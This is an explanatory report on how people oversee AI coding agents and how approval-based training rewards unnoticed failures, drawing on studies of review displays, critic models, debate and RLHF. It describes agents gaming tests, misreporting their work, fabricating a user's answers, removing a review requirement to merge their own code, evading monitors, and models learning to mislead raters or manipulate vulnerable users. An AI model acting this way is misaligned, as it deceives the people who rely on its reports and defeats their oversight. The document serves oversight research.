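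Experienced users let agents do more without approval. In Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as Blockchain News reported, new users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving every step to watching for problems, and they may also have set harder tasks, on which agents went wrong more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the increase in automatic approval may just be people adjusting the product to their liking.

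Many users no longer get these requests. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, an AI classifier reviews actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers.

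However, the classifier mainly guards against damage. It does block some attempts to avoid checks, such as retrying a failed deployment with verification turned off. But according to Anthropic's description of the design, edits to files inside the project folder skip the classifier because the user can review them later. If an agent writes the expected answers into a program or loosens a test in that folder, whoever reviews the changes has to catch it.

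### Passed tests and other shortcuts

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used several shortcuts when they reviewed changes. The most important for gaming was treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One developer had the agent run the tests and show the results, because they were easier to read than the code. Another argued that if people reviewed the tests thoroughly enough, they would never need to read the code.

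Tests can miss problems even when the agent isn't gaming them. In 2025, METR found that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project maintainers' tests on 38% of a set of real software issues. METR reviewed some of the submissions by hand, and none was ready to merge. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but a test suite still covers only the requirements that someone turned into tests.

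Gaming makes the shortcut worse because it weakens the link between passing and being correct. Suppose half of an agent's solutions are correct and all of those pass. If 10% of the incorrect ones also pass by luck, then 91% of passing solutions are correct. Now suppose the agent works on its incorrect solutions until 60% of them pass, without making any of them correct. Only about 63% of passing solutions are now correct, although the test report for a passing solution looks the same in both cases. The pass rate has also risen from 55% to 80%, which an overseer could easily mistake for progress.

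*SpecBench* points out that developers come to rely on the test suite because agents write more code than anyone can review. The pressure to rely on tests is therefore greatest on large projects, where a reviewer is least likely to come across a gamed result while reading the code.

Another shortcut was to trust that the agent had followed its plan. One developer said he looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. The agent proposes a plan before it runs into difficulties, so the plan doesn't show any trick the agent turns to later.

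Developers also skimmed the agent's explanations and summaries to see whether they matched its work. This can expose a careless mistake, but the agent writes the summaries and may misreport its work in them.

Developers trusted agents more in areas the developers themselves did not know well, such as an unfamiliar programming library. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement helps rule out random errors, but it is much weaker evidence against gaming, because two agents that face the same flawed test may well exploit the same flaw.

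Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary because agents produce more output than people can read, not as laziness. That seems fair, since a developer who read every line would lose much of the time the agent saves. But the shortcuts mostly rely on material the agent produces or can optimise for.

### What users notice

Users do catch a lot of bad behaviour. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 20,574 real coding sessions, some of them from SWE-chat, for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118 such episodes. In 22.58% of them, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately, usually by claiming success too early. For example, an agent would say a feature worked, and the developer would immediately reply that it still failed.

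Many of these false reports were probably honest mistakes, but they were easy to catch because the developer could try the feature and see the result within seconds. A developer can't check as quickly whether code handles rare inputs correctly or whether an experiment produced a certain number.

Inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the episodes over time, even as developers objected less often overall. Among the few episodes with a visible resolution, 91.49% required explicit pushback from the developer, and the agent corrected itself in only 2.99%. The method exaggerates this contrast because Tang and colleagues counted only episodes in which the developer had objected, which excludes cases where an agent corrected its mistake before anyone complained.

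Developers who worked with an agent inside a code editor objected more than twice as often as those who used it from the command line (0.132 versus 0.051 episodes per turn). Logs of objections can't show whether this is because agents in editors make more mistakes or because people who work alongside an agent notice more of them.

The same problem affects *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection of complaints from Reward Hacking in the Wild. It gathers reports from GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X, and an AI classifier sorts each into one or more categories. The published part contains 3,607 incidents and leaves out the posts from X. The project describes the incidents as "Reports, not verified events."

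| Category | Reports | Share of the 3,607 |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 1,566 | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% |
| Reward hacking | 217 | 6.0% |
| Metric spoofing | 87 | 2.4% |
| Test tampering | 45 | 1.2% |

Even if no report appeared in more than one of the last three categories, together they would make up less than 10% of the collection. This doesn't show that gaming is rare, because people usually find out when an agent deletes their files, but someone whose agent weakened a test may never know to report it. Even those who notice have to care enough to write a public post. The collection is good evidence that users sometimes catch gaming, and it provides real cases to study, but it can't show what fraction of gaming they catch.

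Estimating that fraction requires someone to search for gaming whether or not a user complained. Transluce did some of this with 8,600 real transcripts from SWE-chat and from its own staff's use of coding agents. It had an AI model read each transcript and compare the agent's claims and actions with the evidence there. A second model then argued against every case the first had rated severe. As Baumann and colleagues report, Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and severe "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens or bypasses a check on its work, in 1.9%.

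These percentages aren't directly comparable to the much higher 22.58% that Tang and colleagues found for inaccurate reports. Transluce's percentages are shares of all sessions and count only severe cases, while Tang and colleagues' figure is a share of episodes that had already drawn an objection. Transluce also relied on AI models for its judgements, and a single user's sessions supplied almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user had written unusually explicit review rules. The rates don't show how many cases the users noticed, so they don't give a human catch rate either.

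Two of Transluce's cases suggest what helps a user notice gaming while the agent is still working. In one, an agent was supposed to interview its user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the answers, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user objected at once because they knew they hadn't been asked anything.

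In the other case, a project's rules required a reviewer's approval before new code could enter the main version. The agent removed that requirement, merged its own code and then restored it. It told the user that the automatic tests had passed and that it was merging now. Both statements were true, and neither gave the user a reason to check the settings.

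## Displays, checklists and AI critiques that help people find faults

The agent that removed a review requirement and then restored it left both steps in its trace, but the user would have had to find them among everything else it did. A full trace is too long for most people to read, and a summary may leave out the faulty step. Researchers have tried to make faults easier to find with better displays of the trace and with AI models that point out possible faults. In the experiments below, they tested these aids on ordinary or planted errors, not on gaming.

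### What people miss in a standard trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent's standard trace shows its plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

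In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One of the 9 finished attempts to put a pizza in an online cart went wrong, as did 5 of 10 to list a recipe site's tuna appetisers and 10 of 12 to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with day tickets for a family. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza run, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

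Participants found the trace wordy, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Even those who noticed a problem did not always investigate it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Three shorter displays

The second study tested three ways to condense the trace:

- a flowchart of the main actions, in order;
- a short text that justifies the answer, with citations that open the relevant screenshots;
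- a specification, which lists the requirements a correct answer must meet, with a tick beside each one the agent met, and the assumptions the agent made (for example, that a family buying museum membership won't bring guests).

Participants judged three finished tasks with each display, two with a wrong answer and one with a right answer. They could still open the full trace.

| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per task |
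|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People judged most accurately with the specification, but the first column represents just 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, and each display had a different set of tasks. Luck or easier tasks could explain much of the difference. People also spent the most time on the specification, which may have helped them regardless of its design.

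The reasons participants gave are more informative than the scores. When they accepted a wrong answer, they most often said the agent's process had seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable."

A flowchart of an agent's main steps can persuade people that a wrong answer is right, because a good run and a bad run can share the same steps. In the aquarium task, both open the website, look up the prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the cost of the passes. They differ only in whether the youth price came from the website or from a guess, which the flowchart doesn't show. A person who sees that the steps match what they would have done takes this as support for the answer, but the match only rules out a bad plan, not a badly executed step. A flowchart can miss specification gaming for the same reason. "Write the code, run the tests, fix what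 fails" is a sensible process, but it also describes a run in which the agent fixed a failure by loosening the test.

Leaving out the agent's process also caused problems. Participants went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some found it hard to interpret a list of requirements without knowing what the agent had done.

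### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification and the full trace in one interface. Clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

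| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Effect size g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence in wrong approvals (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so it is unclear from this study whether the interface helps. The time saved on caught errors could also be due to chance. Only the interval for the rise in confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

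The accuracy figures amount to 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface and 35 with the standard trace. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, but rejected two right answers with the standard trace and none with the new interface. Participants therefore approved 11 wrong answers in each condition, and they were more confident in these approvals when they used the new interface.

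Participants could use a web browser, and many checked the answer by doing the task themselves. This may have reduced the differences in the results, and few people would go to that trouble in everyday use.

The green ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the lists by hand and ticked requirements according to the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Suppose the user in the aquarium task asks for the youth ticket price, and the list includes "uses the youth ticket price". If the agent guesses a price and reports it as the youth price, that requirement still gets a tick. The user then sees the same claim in two places and may take the tick as confirmation of the agent's report.

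A display that draws only on the trace can help people find a difference that is already in their observation O, but it can't add one.

The list of assumptions was more useful in this respect because it showed users choices they might disagree with, but it couldn't show them what the agent had failed to look at. One participant could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

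### Finding a step is easier than judging the work

Newer displays help people navigate a trace. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram. Twenty people looked at ten real traces and answered multiple-choice questions, such as where an error occurred or what caused it. They got 95% right in an average of 44 seconds with VibeTrace, and 76% right in 100 seconds with the agent's ordinary log. In a similar test with eight people, *AgentGUI* (2026) raised accuracy from 80% to 93% and saved time.

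These gains are larger and clearer than those Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found, but the participants had an easier job because they were asked where the error occurred and so knew there was one. An overseer first has to suspect an error, and the trace may contain nothing that prompts them to.

*ExCritique* (2026), which tests an interactive tool for reviewing AI-written explanations in bulk, comes closer to measuring what an overseer needs. People using the tool identified more problematic explanations than people using a baseline tool, even in a short, timed task. This is an improvement only if they didn't also flag many more good explanations.

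VibeTrace bases its diagram on recorded actions because the developers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed distrusted agents' summaries of their own work. This would matter for detecting gaming, because the diagram would show an edit to a test file whether or not the agent mentioned it.

### How a critic model works

A person using a display still has to notice the fault, while a critic model reads a task and an answer and comments on what may be wrong. Using a critic model assumes that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one.

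*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) describes an early experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained a model to imitate critiques that people had written of text summaries. Paid raters then listed all the flaws they could find in new summaries. Some raters also saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. With this help they found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time.

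Some of the summaries contained a flaw that another rater had deliberately made hard to detect. Raters found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. Such flaws are closer to gaming than ordinary errors are because someone meant them to go unnoticed, though that person was a human rater, not an AI agent.

The share of valid comments barely changed (71% with help, 73% without), but raters made more comments overall, so they also made more invalid ones. Valid comments rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

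McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code and trained their critic, CriticGPT, on human ratings:

1. Contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. They check that an existing critic misses the bug at least once in three tries.
2. They rate several critiques of the altered code. The ratings cover whether a critique catches the planted bug, whether it omits serious problems, whether it contains invented faults or trivial complaints, and how helpful it is overall.
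3. A reward model learns to predict the overall rating, and the critic trains against it, as the robot hand did with its reward predictor.
4. When the critic is in use, a search procedure produces 28 candidate critiques and selects one.

Contractors often can't tell whether a critique of unfamiliar code is right, but if they know about one planted bug, they can at least check whether the critique found it.

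The last step selects the critique with the highest value of

r + λh,

where r is the predicted rating, h is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ is a setting that rewards longer critiques. Suppose one critique has a rating of 3.0 and comments on two passages, and another has a rating of 2.6 and comments on five. With λ = 0.1 the shorter one wins, by 3.2 to 3.1. With λ = 0.2 the longer one wins, by 3.6 to 3.4. Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help human raters most.

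CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent around 50 minutes on each piece of code. Contractors wrote more complete reviews when they started from CriticGPT's comments than when they worked alone. These assisted reviews contained fewer invented faults and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than reviews written without help. The contractors mostly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, which would explain why the assisted reviews had fewer invented faults than CriticGPT's critiques but were no more thorough.

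McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, but picking out answers that deserve a second look is itself useful. Most of the critic's reports did not lead to a much lower rating, so an overseer who relied on it would spend a lot of time on minor or invented problems.

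The code in these tests was short enough to fit in a single answer. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many parts of a program, which an agent working on a large project could easily introduce.

### Checking the critic

Current models write far better critiques than those of 2022 and 2024, but the person still has to decide which comments to believe. *EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts do this by planting errors in the output of an AI judge that assesses teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct output. They changed their own ratings almost as often after seeing correct output (17%) as after seeing a planted error (21%). Spotting a bad critique and making good use of critiques seem to be partly separate skills.

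A shared critique can also make reviewers less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper and four people are weak evidence, but if the critique pulled the ratings together, sharing one risks losing a serious objection that only one reviewer would raise. Investigating anything that even one reviewer flags works best when reviewers have not all started from the same list of faults.

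### Debate with a human judge

In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Unlike a single adviser, each model has an opponent that is meant to expose its mistakes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A separate group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, whether or not it was true. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance, but their confidence rose.

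The improvement with debate is encouraging, but the final score is not much better than a coin toss. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. With about 90 people in that group and 80 in the other, the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance.

Combining the judges' answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues reanalysed the data as group votes weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Weighting votes this way works only if people tend to be more confident when they are right. These judges met that condition, since those who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time. But the people who checked agents' code without help were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they repaired it.

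Other experiments are less favourable. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and let them question an AI model that they knew was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Overall, participants were right 71% of the time, below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer. Reading the arguments made no clear difference to overall accuracy, but participants who had read them moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions it got wrong. The result for those questions came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

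Debate also has an advantage in such tests because one debater always argues for the truth. An overseer checking an agent's work has that advantage only if a model has found the fault and argues that it is a fault.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the clearest comparison of different kinds of help. People checked the accuracy of sentences written by an AI model. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Groups of about 70 people saw different parts of its output, and one group saw none of it. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. The fact-checker was right about only 60% of these, while unaided people were right about 69.3%.

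Showing people just the search results and quotations was the only form of help that clearly improved overall accuracy, which was 73.3% for this group. They did better than unaided people when the fact-checker's verdict, which they couldn't see, was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right (86%) but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing people opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate", as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor harmed them, possibly because they ignored both.

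The quotations helped because people could compare them with the sentence and judge for themselves. A critique that points to a particular line of code helps in a similar way, because the reader can read or run that line. A green tick gives the reader a conclusion but no new evidence to check it against, so it can make people faster or more confident without making them more accurate.

But outside evidence is not always enough to reveal faults. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants read an AI model's answers and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, whether or not the model guided their research. Seeing an answer first makes it easy to notice evidence that supports it and overlook evidence that doesn't.

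An aid can also stop being useful as people improve. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with more practiced raters, the quotations no longer raised accuracy, and the full output, which included a verdict and confidence score, lowered it. An aid therefore needs retesting on the people who use it every day.

For an overseer who suspects gaming, direct evidence would be a list of the tests the agent changed, or the result of running the original tests on its code. It would be best to look at this evidence before reading the agent's summary.

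## When training rewards an agent for looking good to its overseer

In training, the faults people have to find often depend on which faults they caught before, unlike in the experiments on displays and critics. When developers train an agent on people's approval, it produces more of the work that people approve, including failures they mistake for successes, and fewer of the failures they notice. The robot hand learned to hover this way.

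The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which grew out of the robot-hand work. It trains a model to get high scores from a reward model that predicts people's ratings.

### How approval selects for unnoticed failures

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and solves 60. Its overseer approves all the correct work, but also 10% of the failed work, because that portion looks finished. Training then makes the failed work more polished until the overseer approves half of it.

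| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 60 | 60 |
| Failed tasks approved | 4 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| All tasks approved | 64 | 80 |
| Wrong share of approved work | 6% | 25% |

The developer could mistake the rise in approval for progress, as with a rising pass rate on tests. If the overseer still approved only 10% of failures, an approval rate of 80% would mean that the agent solved about 78% of its tasks. But the approval rate doesn't show whether the agent solved more tasks or the overseer approved more of its failures.

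If p is the share of tasks solved and f is the share of failures approved, the approval rate is

p + (1 − p)f.

An agent gains less approval from real improvement when its overseer is easier to fool. If p, the share of tasks the agent solves, rises by one percentage point, the approval rate rises by 1 − f points, where f is the share of unsolved tasks that win approval anyway. This gain is 0.9 points at the start but only 0.5 by the end, because half of the newly solved tasks would have won approval without being solved.

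Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a formula for an idealised version of RLHF that shows where the extra polish comes from. If a model gives response y with probability π₀(y) before training, and the response earns reward r(y), then after training its probability is proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)),

where β measures how hard the training pushes. Now take the 40 tasks that the agent can't solve. Before training, 10% of its attempts look finished and earn a reward of 1, while the other 90% earn 0. If e^β is 9, the share that looks finished after training is

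(0.1 × 9) / (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.5.

This is the rise from 10% to 50% in the example. On the 60 tasks the agent can solve, every attempt already wins approval, so nothing changes. The agent doesn't need to be trying to deceive anyone, since the training only makes some of its existing failures more frequent. Developers can get the same effect without training if they generate seven attempts at each task and keep the one with the highest reward. On a task the agent can't solve, the chance that at least one of the seven failed attempts looks finished is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

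The result would be better if the agent could sometimes solve the 40 hard tasks. If 10% of its attempts were correct and another 10% were polished failures, the same training would raise each share to about 35%. Training on approval therefore does the most damage on tasks that are beyond the agent's ability, where the agent can earn the reward only by making its work look finished.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

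In the example, the overseer might miss failures through haste or lack of skill. Lang and colleagues analyse a case in which the rater reasons well but sees only part of the run. The rater's inferred value V(x) is an average over everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely each possibility seems. The rater's choices between runs depend on V, so with enough comparisons a standard reward model learns V, and the agent maximises

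J_obs(π) = the average of V(x) over the runs that policy π produces,

instead of J*(π), the average of R*(x).

The rater can also undervalue a run, and the underestimation error, max(0, R* − V), mirrors the overestimation error. If E⁺ is the average overestimation error over a policy's runs and E⁻ is the average underestimation error, then

J_obs − J* = E⁺ − E⁻.

Compare the policy that looks best to the rater with the policy that is truly best, and suppose they are different and neither comes first on both measures. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J*, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues name the two possibilities:

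- **Deceptive inflation:** compared with a reference policy, the agent's runs lead to more overestimation, and they look better to the rater.
- **Overjustification:** compared with a reference policy, the agent's runs lead to less underestimation, but their true value is lower.

Discarding the error messages from a failed installation is an example of deceptive inflation. A little suspicion from the user does not prevent it. In one of the paper's simulations, a user who sees no message about the software thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it. Training on this user's choices still teaches the agent to hide failures.

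Overjustification can happen when a user is too suspicious. Suppose an installer reports only errors, so a successful installation produces no message. A user who takes silence to mean the agent skipped the job will rate good runs too low. The agent then learns to turn on detailed logging to prove that it did the work, even though the user would rather not have the long log. The user's estimate becomes more accurate, but the run is worse for them overall.

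Lang and colleagues also gave the training process a correct model of what the user sees and believes. This led to the best policy in three of four simulated cases, though the paper attributes one of these to luck. Standard training found the best policy in none. In the remaining case, the user's choices didn't contain enough information, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The method also requires knowing what each rater believes, which nobody does in practice.

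These results assume a perfectly trained agent and unlimited comparisons. They show which way training pushes an agent, but measuring how far it pushes a real model requires an experiment with people.

### An experiment with time-limited raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's work from before and after its training, then compared their verdicts with the truth. The models gave single answers rather than working through many steps as agents do. But training had shaped the wrong answers, which makes them closer to specification gaming than the errors planted in most studies of human overseers.

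In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program for a difficult coding problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether the program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

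Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from users of the website Chatbot Arena. For programming they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for a problem. This reasonably imitated how raters checked programs, since raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

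| Setting | Change in human approval | Wrong approvals before | Wrong approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's summary gives the increases in wrong approvals as 24.1% for questions and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. Wrong approvals rose by about 60% relative to their starting rates in both cases. The rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the problems did not become harder.

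The model's accuracy barely changed or fell slightly. In the general-reward setting, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 in accuracy alongside the 9.4-point rise in approval.

The raters were as careful after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors on the trained model's answers, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

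Their comments help explain what had changed. Before training, the model often supported a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it supported them with made-up statistics or selective quotations. Its wrong programs had fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first. They were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so raters had to rely on their own tests. In one case, a rater approved the trained model's program because it passed all of the rater's tests, although it passed only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first one.

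Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

They also tried an automated detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognising bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but little better than chance on the errors in this experiment. A detector's success on planted misbehaviour may therefore be weak evidence that it can catch misbehaviour that emerges from training.

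### The dispute over the training set-up

A year later at ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the reported effect may come from serious bugs. They had planned to build on the experiment and found the bugs when they read its code.

During training, the software cut each passage to its first 482 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as having too little information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

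The model therefore faced the same problem as the agent with the 40 tasks it couldn't solve. The model usually couldn't find the right answer, so it could earn more reward only by arguing better for a guess. When the critics ran the original code themselves, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

The critics then corrected one of the three settings, the questions with the general reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the whole passage, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that could read longer texts. They also asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70% during training, while in the original set-up it had stayed near 50%, the level of random guessing. The reward rose along with accuracy, and the reward hacking disappeared.

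A control run makes the cause less clear. When Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened passages but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet they still found no reward hacking. The missing text explains why the original model could not become more accurate, but the new model or the new prompts must account for at least part of the disappearance of reward hacking. They also counted reward hacking only if accuracy fell while the reward rose. By that standard, a model whose arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat would not count, although it would still mislead people.

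Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they measured p but not f from the earlier example. They showed that a better training set-up produces fewer wrong answers, but did not test whether people catch the remaining ones more easily.

The critics did not rerun the programming experiment either. Its software had cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in programming.

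Wen and colleagues replied that they had included flawed reward models by design. They said they had not prompted the model to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception, or explicitly rewarded deception. Widely used training software often shortens texts, they said, and many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree but maintained that the deception was unintended.

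The critics are right that this matters for estimating how often ordinary training will produce such a model, and the original paper should have mentioned it. A company that wants correct answers would normally give its model the source text. The human measurements are less affected, because the raters did have the passage and still approved 65% to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers. Whatever caused the model to argue this way, three minutes with the passage was not enough for most raters to catch the errors. The programming result also has a close parallel in current practice, where coding agents often train on tests that cover only part of what a program should do.

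### When the raters are the users

Users judge answers to their own questions, often after telling the model a good deal about themselves, whereas paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions and the model knows nothing about them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model trains on user feedback. Micah Carroll, who co-led this work, is also one of the critics of the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but he accepts that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

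One AI model simulated the users and gave a thumbs up or down, and a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained repeatedly on those ratings. In one scenario, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often told them the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another, users described harmful desires, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

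Realistically, not every user would reward this, so the researchers varied the share who did. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from what they had said about themselves and encouraged only them. It gave everyone else sensible advice.

This behavior is hard for an overseer to discover by sampling conversations. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a vulnerable user, and could then reasonably conclude that the model is safe. Standard tests also missed it. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

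Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's benchmark scores, so it looked safer. They then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and more often steered users away from booking. Steering is harder for users to detect, because someone who turns up without a ticket will eventually discover the lie, while someone who decides not to travel may never suspect anything. Training had again favoured behaviour that the overseer, in this case the filtering model, failed to catch.

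The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers chose scenarios where they expected problems, and they call the feedback in one of them unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to target a small group of users, but not how common such users are or whether commercial training would have this effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public case with real users came a few months later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

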